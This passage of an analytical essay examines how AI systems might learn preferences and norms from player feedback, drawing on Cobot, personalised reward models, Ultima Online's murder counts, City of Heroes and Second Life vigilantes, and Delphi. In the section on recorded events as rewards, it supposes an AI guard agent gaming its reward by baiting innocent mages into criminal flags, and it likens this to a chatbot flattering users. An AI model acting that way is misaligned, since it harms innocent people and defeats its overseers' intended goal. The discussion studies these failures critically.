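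Shelton's algorithm also stores each user's wishes separately from their votes. Suppose one user wants only action A and another wants an even mix of A and B. The algorithm casts the first user's vote for A and the second user's for B, which produces the even mix. If the first user left and the program kept the old votes, it would do only B, although the remaining user wants an even mix. The algorithm avoids this by working out new votes from the stored wishes whenever someone comes or goes.

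This would have made a noticeable difference for User M, whose learned policy was so concentrated that nearly all of its 0.99 probability must have gone to one of the two kinds of roll call. If the other players' near-even policies reflect a real wish for an even mix, the algorithm will cast their votes against M's favourite. The table gives the resulting probability of a roll call of either kind, treating the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people, as a single situation.

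| Players present with M | Averaging the policies | Shelton's voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

With 19 others in the room, M has no influence under Shelton's voting, since an even choice would also give 0.22. This seems harsh if those 19 never trained Cobot, because treating a lack of feedback as a wish for variety counts their silence as votes against M's preferences. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards M's tastes when M was there, which suggests that other players did not cancel out M's influence so completely in practice.

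Shelton also argues that under his method users gain nothing by lying about what they like, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee this. It means only that no one gains from changing their own votes while everyone else's stay fixed. Someone who feigns a preference from the start also changes how the algorithm votes for the others, and may do better as a result.

### Personalised reward models

Most developers who later trained language models on human preferences instead fitted one reward model to everybody. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the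 time.

The remedy proposed by Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind resembles Cobot's separate policies, but it also addresses the shortage of feedback. Cobot learned each player's tastes from scratch, whereas their method first uses many raters' choices to learn a set of features that people in general care about. A user's reward for an answer is then a weighted sum of its features, and only the weights differ between users. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for humour. Someone with weights of 1 and −1 gives it 0.6, while someone with the opposite weights gives it −0.6. In practice the learned features don't have names like these, and users don't need to be able to describe them.

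A new user has to rank only about 30 pairs of answers for the model to fit the weights. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same design. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the work further by choosing the pairs about which the model is most uncertain. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also reduces it, by learning starting weights that need little adjustment. Thirty rankings is still more feedback than most of Cobot's trainers gave, since 218 of the 254 gave it feedback 20 times or fewer.

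Barreto and colleagues also prove a result that bears on User M. With m raters who each judge n examples, the bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population depends mainly on

(W/n + B) / m

where W measures how much the error varies within one rater's examples and B how much it varies from rater to rater. More examples from the same people shrink only W/n. Even with unlimited feedback from each, B/m remains, and only more raters can reduce it. M's 594 events say a great deal about M and almost nothing about the other 253 players. If a developer can afford a fixed number of judgements for learning the shared features, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person.

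The researchers tested this method on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. After ten examples from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's choices. In another test, existing reward models served as the users. The benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also use constructed or simulated preferences. Such users have fixed tastes and answer every question, so they cannot reproduce the two things that made Cobot's average reward misleading.

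Results are less encouraging where the material is closer to real people. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, took 2,830 questions that people had asked and wrote two good answers to each, only one of which met that person's requirements. Without any information about the user, the best model they tested picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell when the researchers added users' raw histories, and recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely requirements. None of the reward models they had fine-tuned for personalisation passed 68%, but some of those methods expect several questions from each user and the dataset had one, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with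 human ratings of personalised answers. Its human raters agreed only moderately with each other, which is a good reason to let the user concerned be the judge.

But many users give little or no feedback. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant and sorted users by how often they had pressed like or dislike in the past 30 days. Most had done so rarely or never, even though the researchers had started from sessions with explicit negative feedback. Feedback in LambdaMOO was lopsided too, and Cobot adapted to M and S but remained generic for nearly everyone else. Training a separate model for each user keeps the preferences of frequent raters from being imposed on everyone else, but it does not show what users who give little feedback want.

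### People who are not in the room

The worst any of Cobot's nine actions could do was bore people or clutter their screens. Its players therefore taught it tastes, and the results don't show whether they could have taught it ethics. Separate policies also work best for matters of taste. If M likes roll calls and S prefers remarks about the room, neither is wrong, and Cobot can please each of them in turn.

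The method let the people present decide how Cobot behaved, because Shelton's algorithm assumes that an absent user's reward is zero whatever the agent does. This is sensible for roll calls, since a player who has logged off never sees them. But if Cobot had a tenth action, telling the room what it knew about a player who was elsewhere, everyone present might reward it enthusiastically, and the only person with a reason to object would have no effect on what Cobot learned.

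Cobot held information about players, and Isbell and colleagues wrote rules for its use rather than leaving that to training. Players could generally ask only about themselves, and Cobot whispered the answer unless they asked it to answer aloud. Anyone could opt out of the statistics. When an action could harm someone outside the conversation, the designers decided what was acceptable, as LambdaMOO's wizards had with their technical rulings.

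A personal chatbot usually talks with only one person at a time. If 27 of 100 users are swindlers who prefer advice on cheating newcomers, a single reward model for everybody would mostly favour the preferences of the other 73. A personalised model would learn the swindlers' tastes separately and give them better advice on swindling. This would satisfy all 100 users but harm the newcomers.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anything worse for the majority. This is persuasive for matters such as length, formality or technical detail, where an answer affects only the person who asked. She accepts that personalisation has limits and would keep universal safety constraints, so that a model does not adapt to preferences that violate other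 people's rights. Someone still has to decide what those rights are and which requests affect them, because a user's own weights cannot settle either question.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to measure how one person's feedback affects another person. Its "participation alignment externality" is the second person's welfare when training includes the first person's data, minus the second person's welfare when it does not. In the room with M and four indifferent players, averaging the policies raises the probability of a roll call from 0.22 to 0.38. M's participation has an externality of about −0.15 points per action for someone who loses one point of welfare per roll call.

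The measure can cover people who gave no feedback, but only if the developer knows what those people want. Newcomers who lose their savings to a swindler helped by the agent's advice never rated that advice and probably do not know it exists. To protect them, a developer has to consult them or decide on their behalf. If the people consulted disagree, the developer needs a common rule for counting their views, such as a two-to-one vote like LambdaMOO's or a requirement that opposing camps agree.

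## Ultima Online's attempts to score murderers

Two years before Cobot arrived in LambdaMOO, Origin Systems began scoring players' conduct in Ultima Online from events that the game's server recorded. Ultima Online is a graphical medieval fantasy game in which thousands of people fight monsters, practise trades and build houses. Origin, a studio owned by Electronic Arts, opened it in September 1997, and player killing soon became its central conflict. Origin changed its definition of a murderer several times, and in 2000 it added a second world where players could attack one another only by consent.

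### Why the designers left policing to players

Characters who died in Ultima Online could come back to life, but their killers could take everything they had been carrying. *Justice in Ultima Online* (Duranske, 2007) describes groups of ruined newcomers in grey robes begging for food and money near trade centres. *Online Justice Systems* (Sanderson, 2000) reports that gangs waited at key places and ambushed anyone who travelled without a crowd. Sanderson worked for Simutronics, which made competing text games.

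Raph Koster, Ultima Online's lead designer, wanted players to deal with the killers themselves. He told Sanderson that when administrators policed earlier worlds, they either failed or made players resent them, and that policing took more skilled staff than a large commercial game could afford. Some text worlds had a switch that made a player immune to attack, but Koster recalls in *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling* that people got around it, for example by healing the monster that somebody else was fighting. The designers also wanted players to face real ethical choices, as Koster explains in *A UO postmortem of sorts* (2000). If they had written ethics into quests, a cheat website would have published the solutions within weeks.

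The designers made the towns safe and at first supplied no other tools, so some players took up policing themselves. Duranske quotes a 1998 article by Paul Joseph, a law professor, who saw the "bare beginning" of a vigilante movement, well before the organised vigilantes of later games. Self-appointed guardians patrolled dangerous areas, and one group told a notorious killer to change or be hunted down. Koster concluded that there were too few of these police and that they could not punish killers severely enough. Joseph's account shows that players organised, but not how often they won. One former player, commenting under a later post of Koster's, remembers that his guild coped for years by combining role-play with fighting, but newcomers started without a guild.

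The vigilantes also struggled to work out whom to punish. A killer could abandon one character and return as another. Koster (1998) writes in *So Let's Get Practical* that this left the police "holding an empty shell". The vigilantes told the designers that players could not keep track of evildoers and that the server would have to.

### Notoriety, criminal flags and bounties

Ultima Online first gave each character a single score called notoriety. Attacking or stealing from respectable characters lowered it, while attacking evil ones raised it. From 10 October 1997, players could click on a character to see its name in colour, according to UO Second Age's *1997 Patch Notes*. A blue name meant that attacking the character would lower your own notoriety, red meant that it would raise it, and grey meant that it would make no difference. Respectable healers also refused to revive the characters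 with the lowest notoriety.

Koster later decided that notoriety's main flaw was that it put different kinds of behaviour on one scale. A player who had killed a newcomer could hunt monsters until his standing recovered, and his name would then look like that of someone who had never killed anybody. The code also had bugs. For example, when the mind blast spell hurt its caster, the town guards could come for the intended victim. Origin reset every character's notoriety on 12 November, partly because some players had suffered drops that nobody could explain, according to the patch notes for Ultima Online (1997).

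Two weeks before the wipe, Origin had added a criminal flag. Any act that lowered a character's notoriety also marked that character as a criminal for two minutes, during which others could attack them without losing notoriety. Sanderson found two minutes too short for revenge. After an ambush he would run away to heal, and by the time he had recovered he could no longer fight back without penalty.

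From 9 December, victims saw a window when another player killed them and could choose whether to report it. They could let a killing pass if it was an accident, part of a guild war or especially good role-play. A murderer with too many reports lost everything in his bank, and the gold there went towards a bounty on his head. A notice in the nearest town gave his name, his appearance and some of his victims. If a player with better than neutral notoriety and fewer reported murders then killed him, the murderer lost 10% of all his skills and attributes, and the hunter could exchange his head for the gold. Origin soon softened this by limiting the loss of skills to one time, according to Ultima Online's *12th January* patch notes for 1998.

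Those penalties applied to a character, so they did little to deter a player who had made the character to throw away. Thieves took advantage of this by working in pairs near a bank. One would steal from a passer-by. If the victim called the guards, they executed the thief, and his partner took the stolen goods from the body.

### Murder counts

On 11 June 1998 Origin introduced a new reputation system. The patch notes for Ultima Online (1998) list its colours as blue for innocents, grey for criminals and red for murderers. Koster had learned from the earlier notoriety system and wanted the red label to depend only on killing innocent players. Five reported killings in a short period turned a character red. Shops and banks refused to serve red characters, and anyone could kill them on sight.

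The designers also had to decide who had committed a killing. Under the rules in Ultima Online's *The Murder System*, anyone who attacked an innocent was guilty if the victim died before the attacker's criminal flag ran out, even if something else, such as a passing monster, struck the last blow.

But each report expired after the killer had spent eight hours logged in. Someone who played 40 hours a week could therefore kill five people a week indefinitely and stay blue, as long as he spaced out the killings. Altered Gamer's *History Of Multiplayer PC Games* describes killers leaving their characters logged in unattended until their counts ran down. Origin had presumably meant the eight hours as a period of good behaviour, but the server measured only time connected.

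By March 2000 Origin had added a second count that expired much more slowly. UOGuide's *Murder Counts* gives the period as 40 hours per murder, which would cut a patient killer's victims from five a week to one. Characters were marked red based on the slow count and lost skills on dying based on the fast one. Another count, which never fell, rose each time a character turned red, so repeat offenders stayed red permanently.

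Attacks that stopped short of murder brought only the brief criminal flag. Sanderson played for three weeks while writing his article, and strangers attacked him about once a day and killed him three times. If he had reported every killing, the system would have recorded three of the roughly 21 attacks.

### Making a criminal of an innocent player

Killers also learned to use the criminal flag against their victims. Sanderson describes a common trick with area spells, which hurt everyone within a certain distance. Suppose a mage casts one at some monsters while a killer, whose name is still blue, stands nearby.

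| What happens | How the code treats it |
| --- | --- |
| The killer walks into the spell on purpose and gets hurt | The mage has harmed an innocent and turns grey |
| The killer attacks the mage | Anyone may attack a criminal, so this is no offence |
| The mage dies | The victim was a criminal, so there is no murder to report |
| The killer takes the mage's belongings | The body is not an innocent's, so this is no offence either |

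The killer now has the mage's money, a blue name and a murder count of zero. The server correctly recorded that the spell hurt the killer and that the killer attacked someone with a criminal flag. But it didn't record that the killer had chosen to be hurt, and the blame depended on that.

The same thing could happen without a plot. Sanderson once hit a companion by accident in a fight, which turned his name grey, and a stranger killed and robbed him for it. He explained what had happened, but the stranger was not impressed. The stranger may have sincerely believed he was punishing a criminal. The grey name marked Sanderson as one without showing why, so players who relied on the colours repeated the code's mistakes when they policed each other.

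Origin repaired some of these faults one at a time. When the reputation system went live, its known problems included marking a player as a criminal for taking an item from a dead guildmate's body, even though the player might be saving it for its owner. Origin also changed how the system handled provocation, a skill that players used to make one creature attack another. The code had treated the provoker as controlling the creature from then on. In November 1998, according to the patch notes for Ultima Online (1998), Origin began to count provocation as a single act and stopped holding the provoker responsible for what the creature did later. This protected players from blame for events they could not control, but it may also have excused a provoker who knew whom the creature would attack next.

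Victims' reports could have supplied some of the missing knowledge, since a victim knows whether a fight was a friendly duel. But the code allowed only some victims to report, and the mage, who knew exactly how the trick had worked, was not one of them. Sanderson proposed letting victims of theft accuse anyone, with penalties for false accusations, but someone would then have to find out which accusations were false. His employer paid staff to judge such matters, and they still disagreed about whether a player who insulted someone had consented to a fight.

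### Trammel and Felucca

On 4 May 2000 Origin released Ultima Online: Renaissance, which split the game into two copies of the same land that players could travel between, according to UOGuide's *Ultima Online*. Players could still attack one another at will in Felucca, the original, but the code in Trammel, like a locked door in Habitat, made it impossible to attack anyone who had not agreed to fight.

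Gordon Walton, the executive producer responsible for Trammel, explained the decision in a forum post 15 years later. MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online* reports that he recalled the game losing more than 70% of its new players within 60 days because of the killing, and that Electronic Arts had planned to shut it down. Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015) reports that he said Trammel doubled the number of players. In *The neverending griefing discussion*, Koster quotes a chapter he wrote, which says that two years of slowly tightening rules lost the game "many hundreds of thousands of players".

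These recollections are roughly consistent. If a game keeps 30% of its newcomers and has 125,000 subscribers, about 417,000 people must have joined and 292,000 must have left. But the recollections do not show how many left because of killers, since people also quit games because they are bored, busy or unwilling to pay.

The evidence on the doubling is similar. Altered Gamer reports a developer's recollection that subscriptions rose from 110,000 to 220,000, while a forum post, *Best Game Ever*, summarises an article that puts the rise at 125,000 to 245,000. Reports from the time, collected in Superjump's *Ancient Worlds, Part 2*, give 100,000 players by December 1998 and 250,000 subscribers in October 2000. Those figures are compatible with a doubling after May 2000, but some of the growth could have come earlier. Renaissance also doubled the land, made room for more houses and came in a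 box aimed at beginners. Trammel probably kept many newcomers in the game, since it removed what Walton and Koster both say drove them out, but how much of the growth it caused is unknown.

The split left the killers in Felucca short of unwilling victims. Walton regretted part of this, because committed fighters now had to prey on one another. Many players had enjoyed fights that both sides agreed to. Sanderson reports that when Origin let guilds enter a permanent war with all guilds of the opposing side, 10% converted at once.

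In June 2000, after leaving Origin, Koster objected that people in a safe world could no longer be heroes, because they could opt out of fighting evil. He thought that shared enemies and scarce resources hold a community together, and that without an outside enemy it tends to break into cliques and find an enemy among its own members. Fights between volunteers in Felucca could not replace this, since the volunteers had no one to protect.

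This is a serious loss if Koster is right, though nobody seems to have measured the game's social life before and after the split. He also admitted that the designers "never found a way to have the good guys win". A newcomer who lost his clothes to a gang and quit that night got little from the chance to be a hero. Koster eventually said that, if he had to choose, he would keep the player who was minding his own business. His next game, Star Wars Galaxies, mostly used a cautious version of the switch he had resisted.

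Koster has not given up on player government. In 2024 he pointed to Reddit and Discord, which are divided into small areas and give users a great deal of control over each. A commenter replied that people game Reddit too, as moderators. Months after leaving Ultima Online, Koster realised that players might have been able to police it if the punishment had been to take away a killer's ability to kill. That punishment is closer than a bounty to what training tries to do to an AI.

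### Recorded events as rewards

A developer might train an AI agent to guard Felucca by giving it −1 for every innocent it harms and +1 for every criminal it kills. The agent could walk into a mage's area spell, wait for the mage to turn grey, which marks a criminal, and then kill the mage for the same +1 it would get for killing a real bandit. Real bandits may be scarce, but the agent could do this to any mage who cast an area spell. Training would strengthen this behaviour even if the agent had no wish to be cruel. This would be reward hacking, as when a chatbot learns to flatter users for their approval.

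Ultima Online's history supports only part of this prediction. It shows that people who want to get around a score built from recorded events will find ways, even after several repairs. Nobody trained an AI on the game's murder counts, so we can't estimate from this history how quickly an agent would find the same tricks. Still, a developer can check for the fault beforehand by asking whether two people with very different intentions could leave the same record. If so, the reward needs information from outside the record, perhaps from the person the code blamed.

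If 70 of every 100 newcomers leave within two months, a developer who later asks the remaining players what conduct they accept will hear mostly from people who could tolerate the killing. An agent trained on their answers would learn norms that suit the players who stayed.

Players in Felucca might reward an agent for a clever ambush that players in Trammel would hate, and pooling their feedback would give an agent that suited neither place. Separating people by preference would help with that. Cobot's designers separated only the feedback, but Origin separated the people who could get hurt, so a killer who liked ambushes could carry them out only where his victims had chosen to take the risk. Origin's approach is safer when an action harms someone other than the person who enjoys it.

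Whether entering Felucca counted as consent to being attacked depends on how free the choice was. GameSpot's *Ultima Online* review notes that all the existing houses and castles stood in Felucca and that players could not yet build in Trammel. A player who crossed Felucca to reach a house he had spent a year paying for had not necessarily agreed to be ambushed on the way. An agent that treated his presence there as consent would make the same kind of mistake as the code that flagged the mage as a criminal.

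## Players who punish other players in City of Heroes and Second Life

City of Heroes, an online superhero game that opened in 2004, also had areas where players could attack one another, but players disagreed about what they were agreeing to when they entered. David Myers, a media professor at Loyola University in New Orleans, played a hero called Twixt and attacked villains in these areas. Other players responded with insults, expulsion and death threats. The game did not flag Twixt as a criminal, as Ultima Online might have, so the case against him came almost entirely from the players' reactions. An AI system that learned from those reactions would have rated his conduct as very bad, but the players may have been punishing him for harming people, for being different, or for both.

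### Twixt in Recluse's Victory

In *Play Redux*, Myers (2010) describes Recluse's Victory, a City of Heroes zone that opened in 2006 to characters of levels 40 to 50. Heroes and villains competed for seven fortified pillboxes, and a side won by holding six. To capture a pillbox, a player destroyed its four turrets and then operated a control for five seconds without interruption. Each side also had a base, where security drones instantly vaporised any enemy within reach and sent them back across the map.

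Many players used the zone for other things. A Times-Picayune article, reposted by a forum user as *"gamer" professor conducts sociological study* (2009), says that heroes and villains chatted there and fought computer-controlled enemies instead of each other. *Griefing, Massacres, Discrimination, and Art* (Humphreys and de Zwart, 2012) adds that villains went there to "farm" (repeat easy fights for the rewards) and that players held friendly "fight club" duels. By custom, other players left them alone. Twixt attacked the farmers, broke up the duels when it suited him and turned down invitations to join teams.

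Twixt angered people most by "droning". He had a power that pulled an opponent from a distance to his side. He would stand next to a drone, a computer-controlled fighter, and pull a villain over for the drone to defeat. He also did this among other computer-controlled fighters. Players had discussed both tactics at length on the forums and rejected them. Twixt's opponents petitioned the operator, NCsoft, to ban him. NCsoft's moderators acted against obscene language but not against droning, so Myers concluded that the official rules allowed it.

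He played this way for about a year on three servers. By his own account, he won the zone hundreds of times and his opponents won it fewer than 20 times. On an average night he defeated 10 to 20 villains and died once or twice at most.

Players first asked him to stop, then called him stupid, childish or mentally ill. His supergroup, a lasting team like a guild, expelled him in March 2007 after he droned a respected member who was playing as a villain. One opponent swore to kill him in real life. The Escapist reports that players accused him of using racist slurs and of being a paedophile, and that some tried to find and publish his real name and address. Players also turned on anyone who fought beside him. Others who relied on teleporting stopped using it or left the zone.

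Myers compares this to the "breaching experiments" of Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist whose students broke everyday conventions to see how people would restore order. He concludes that the players were defending their social order for its own sake, ignoring the rules of the game, and stopping one another from discovering what the game made possible. Humphreys and de Zwart judge the players less harshly. They think the players understood that the zone was a social place as well as a contest. Players could not change the code or ban anyone, so they used humiliation and exclusion instead.

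### What the players' custom may have protected

Myers says that being droned carried no penalty. *Transgressive Behavior*, a post about the affair on the blog Broken Toys, called this claim a serious mistake, then added a correction after some players pointed out that deaths to drones carried no penalty, at least by then. In 7thCynic's forum thread *'Twixt'?*, a player called iltat explains that a death to any other computer-controlled enemy put a character in "debt", which halved the experience it earned until the player had worked the debt off. Working off a full load could take more than three hours.

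Players incurred no debt when they lost to another player, according to a player's letter to Myers that DarkMaster posted in *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*. So a villain whom Twixt beat in a fight could carry on, while one he dropped among computer-controlled soldiers might lose most of an evening's progress. That gave players a good reason for a custom against dropping villains there, whether or not they liked Twixt.

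The custom against droning is harder to defend, since the victim apparently lost only the time it took to get back. Players could protect themselves with a cheap consumable item, and one player credits Twixt with teaching people to use it. This supports Myers's view that the custom kept players from exploring the game. But a commenter on The Alexandrian, a blog about role-playing games, says that the developers had put the drones there to stop ambushes on arriving players. The commenter adds that the developers admitted droning was a design flaw but thought it too minor to fix. If so, NCsoft's inaction reflected its priorities more than its approval. Myers had taken the company's silence for consent, but it is as hard to interpret as the silence of Cobot's players.

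Myers told his correspondent that droning was not representative of how he played. He wrote that in a typical session he killed 24 villains, died once and took 84 pillboxes, not counting anyone killed by drones or other computer-controlled characters. But iltat remembers that Twixt died a lot and often pulled people out of fights already under way, which doesn't fit the picture of a zone where nobody else fought.

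Players were reacting to more than Myers's tactics. He also celebrated kills with catchphrases, posted long lists of the people he had beaten and mocked them in verse. Myers says he played largely in silence at first, and one of the death threats he quotes dates from October 2006, so taunting may not explain all of the hostility. But he never tested droning and taunting separately on different servers, so his study cannot separate their effects. His results from the three servers are not independent either, because his reputation spread through forums that all three shared.

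Wirman, in *Play Redux is Solo-Play*, asks how much one expert player can establish about a game that thousands play. She also criticises Myers for not examining his role as both keen player and academic, and for not discussing the ethics of his research. The people he provoked had not agreed to take part in a study. Someone called VickiVee wrote to his university asking it to review the study, and the letter reached the head of its ethics board, according to a player in the forum thread *Regarding Twixt*. Myers says he at first only wanted to get better at winning the zone, so it isn't clear when his playing became research.

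Artic_Chill_44, who started that thread in *Regarding Twixt*, was probably Twixt's most frequent victim. Artic_Chill_44 used the zone to level up villains, had no interest in fighting other players and admits that this was a misuse of it. Most heroes killed such a player once or twice and moved on. By this account, Twixt gave up on the pillboxes and hunted Artic_Chill_44 for hours at a time, killing the player hundreds of times over several months. Other villains learned to use Artic_Chill_44 as bait. Artic_Chill_44 remembers crying over it on more than a couple of nights.

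This is one angry person's memory after about three years, but it includes admissions that a purely self-serving account would omit. Artic_Chill_44 reverses Myers's story by describing Twixt as the enforcer, a man who policed play "by the rules in the strictest sense" and drove out loners who wanted to use the zone differently. If a learner treated every kill as a punishment, Twixt's hundreds of kills would look like strong evidence that farming was wrong, though they all came from one man. His share of the feedback would be as disproportionate as User M's was with Cobot.

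### The superheroes of Second Life

Most of the people who punished Twixt acted on impulse, but in Second Life a volunteer group called Justice League Unlimited went after griefers regularly. The company Linden Lab opened Second Life in 2003, and residents built most of its buildings, clubs and shops. The group's members dressed as comic-book superheroes. According to the group's own account, published by SCIFI.radio (2011), an internet station that grew out of it, they began as a few friends who liked comics, and strangers who saw their costumes asked them for help.

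The League could not ban anyone. Like every resident, its members could file abuse reports with Linden Lab, but they also kept notes on repeat offenders in a private database, the BrainiacWiki, which made their reports more persuasive than a lone victim's complaint. SCIFI.radio (2010) announced in September that Linden Lab was deleting the accounts of members of a group called Woodbury University and its subgroups, in response to reports from the League and other peacekeeping groups. The League picked its own suspects, gathered the evidence and pressed for the penalty, whereas the formal player juries that other games have tried receive their cases from someone else.

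The League's enemies infiltrated it in return. In January 2010, an agent of the Wrong Hands, a subgroup of Woodbury, tricked someone into handing over part of the wiki, and far more of it leaked in the summer of 2011. The League says that outsiders had got in through a member's account and that two listening devices were in its headquarters for about 15 days that August.

In *Negotiating governance in virtual worlds* (2012), Burcu Bakioglu argues that the leak exposed surveillance across all of Second Life. She uses the case to show how griefing had grown from tasteless pranks into something closer to political protest. But the leakers were not ordinary whistleblowers. Her earlier paper, *Spectacular Interventions of Second Life*, describes griefers who said they caused turmoil for laughs, and the League says it made an enemy of the Woodbury group by interfering with a raid on a Holocaust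 memorial.

Residents who had no part in the feud also objected. A blogger at modemworld.me (2011) accused the League of compiling dossiers on anyone it considered a threat. Search Engine Watch's *The Good, The Bad & The Ugly* reported on a quarrel over the publication of people's real identities. The Alphaville Herald, a newspaper about virtual worlds founded by Peter Ludlow, had published a former member's account of the League in 2007. The League accused one of the Herald's journalists of knowing about the theft beforehand and keeping quiet.

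In its defence, the League says it never collected residents' internet addresses. It had considered matching addresses to find people's alternate accounts, while Linden Lab still allowed this, but dropped the idea because it produced too many false positives. It says the thieves altered the leaked pages and released up to six different versions. It also doubts that the outcry was as widespread as it seemed, because by its count 1,036 posts in one forum thread came from Wrong Hands members or from whoever was posting the leaked pages. If that is right, anyone who judged the League by the number of complaints would have counted a few people many times.

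Parts of this defence contradict each other. SCIFI.radio says that the League tracked only banned players and held no private information on users. It then says that the League kept the names and identification numbers of ordinary citizens, made notes on people who did good works, and used public sources to look up the real identities of a few people it thought dangerous. It also says that 99.95% of the files held only a name and number, which leaves 0.05%, but it puts the rest at "half of one percent", which is ten times as many. For every 100,000 residents on file, either 50 or 500 would have had a record of misdeeds. Even if the thieves had forged every leaked page, the League by its own description kept files on people who had broken no rules.

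The League's own reports also give some support to the charge that it punished people by association. The 2010 announcement identifies the deleted accounts by the group their owners belonged to. A later chronology says that when Linden Lab banned Woodbury's third incarnation in July 2011, it also banned Second Life's Bronies, fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The League held it against one critic that she had joined a Wrong Hands leader's fan club, and it dismissed a protest rally because, it said, almost everyone there was a banned Woodbury member under a new name.

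This reasoning has some basis, because banned griefers did come back under new names, as Mr. Bungle had on LambdaMOO, and their associates were one of the few clues to who they were. But an innocent friend has no way to clear himself, and anyone who speaks up for a suspect becomes a suspect too. The heroes who helped Twixt were treated the same way. If a developer trained a moderation system on reports like these, it could learn to treat associating with suspects as the offence.

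### Enforced norms and justified norms

A norm can be widely enforced and still be wrong. Many rules about who may marry whom and who may sit where were unjust, even though people enforced them vigorously and almost unanimously. The Alexandrian accuses Myers of the related mistake of assuming that whatever a game's rules permit must be acceptable. The laws of physics permit murder, but that doesn't make murder acceptable. A commenter called Muninn replies that it is just as fallacious to infer that something is wrong because people say so. Both are right, so neither NCsoft's inaction nor the crowd's anger could show whether Twixt had done wrong.

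Seeing more punishment may not help a learner tell whether a custom protects people from harm or merely enforces conformity. Suppose the learner thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that in either case players would have a 0.9 probability of denouncing someone who broke the custom. For each denunciation, Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The odds therefore stay at 1 to 1, even after a thousand denunciations.

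Now the learner finds out that breaking the custom makes victims lose hours of play. If this were true of 60% of protective customs and 15% of conformist ones, the finding would be four times as likely for a protective custom, and the probability that this custom is protective would rise from 50% to 80%. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, a finding is evidence about a custom's purpose only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

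Artic_Chill_44 would object that crowds are better judges than this, because most people recognise someone mean-spirited when they meet him. That may well be true. If players denounce harmful conduct more readily than harmless oddity, each denunciation is some evidence of harm. But it is much weaker evidence when players copy one another, or join in because they saw others suffer for not joining.

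Delphi, a language model that researchers trained to make moral judgements, has a version of the same problem. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes its training data as 1.7 million examples of people's judgements on everyday situations, many of them from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The model learned that people approve of helping a friend but not of helping a friend spread fake news. Human raters accepted 92.1% of its judgements, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a larger general-purpose model without this training.

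Delphi's 92.1% score was an advance in predicting what people will say, but it measures agreement with raters. If the raters share a prejudice, a model that reproduces it scores higher than one that doesn't. Users of the public demonstration soon found that Delphi rated being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. The model may have learned this from the crowdworkers or from its earlier training text, but either way it had learned a norm that many people have enforced and that has no good justification.

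Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the project in a 2021 response and again in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that an average of crowdworkers' opinions describes what some people think, and that a machine that presents this average as a verdict turns the description into a prescription. They prefer systems whose makers can be held accountable through open and democratic means.

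Delphi's makers replied that they were trying to describe people's moral judgements, and that nobody should take advice from a research prototype. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), more carefully presents Delphi as a predictor of the judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledges the system's cultural narrowness and pervasive biases. It also proposes combining learning from judgements with explicit moral principles, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls.

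The reply answers the charge that Delphi claims moral authority, but it concedes the philosophical point, because predicting disapproval accurately doesn't establish whether it is deserved. Adding good principles helps, but someone has to choose them. Rawls himself wanted to start from the judgements of people who knew the facts and had nothing to gain from the outcome. The players who denounced Twixt knew the facts but had lost fights to him. Crowdworkers have no such grudge, but they may see only a sentence or two describing the situation.

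### Reasons, targets and outsiders

An AI trained on crowd feedback could do better if people had to give a reason with each punishment. Someone can check "You cost me three hours" against the game's code, while "everyone hates you" only repeats the punishment. People do invent reasons afterwards, so it helps to see whether they still object when the reason no longer applies. City of Heroes offers a rough test. Dropping villains among computer-controlled soldiers left them with debt and droning apparently did not, yet players condemned both. Lost progress therefore cannot be the whole reason droning angered them. They also called it unskilled and unfair, which may be a reasonable complaint about sport but is a weaker reason to drive someone out.

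The learner would also need the target's account, preferably before anyone acts on the complaint. Myers could have explained that he was pursuing the zone's official goal, and a Woodbury member could have explained that he had done nothing except join the group. Targets have good reason to lie, but their accounts can be checked too, and their admissions are often more useful than their denials. The same applies to people whom a self-appointed enforcer has punished. Without Artic_Chill_44's account, the learner would see Twixt's kills only as victories in a combat log.

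Neither side in a quarrel is likely to mention how it affects everyone else. The custom in Recluse's Victory suited farmers and duellists, but a hero who had come to capture pillboxes found few allies, and players who liked teleporting had to stop or leave. A norm can also protect outsiders. Visitors to a Holocaust memorial benefit when someone stops a raid on it, even if they never learn of the raid. Residents named in the League's wiki lost some privacy, also without knowing it. Neither group would have filed a report, so a system that learned only from reports would have no record of how they were affected.

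## EVE Online's elected council and organised voting

Players of EVE Online, a space game whose maker is now DeepMind's research partner, have elected the Council of Stellar Management since 2008. Its members tell the company what players want and comment on planned changes. The company has published the ballots without voters' names, so anyone can repeat the count and see how organised groups voted.

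### A council founded after a scandal

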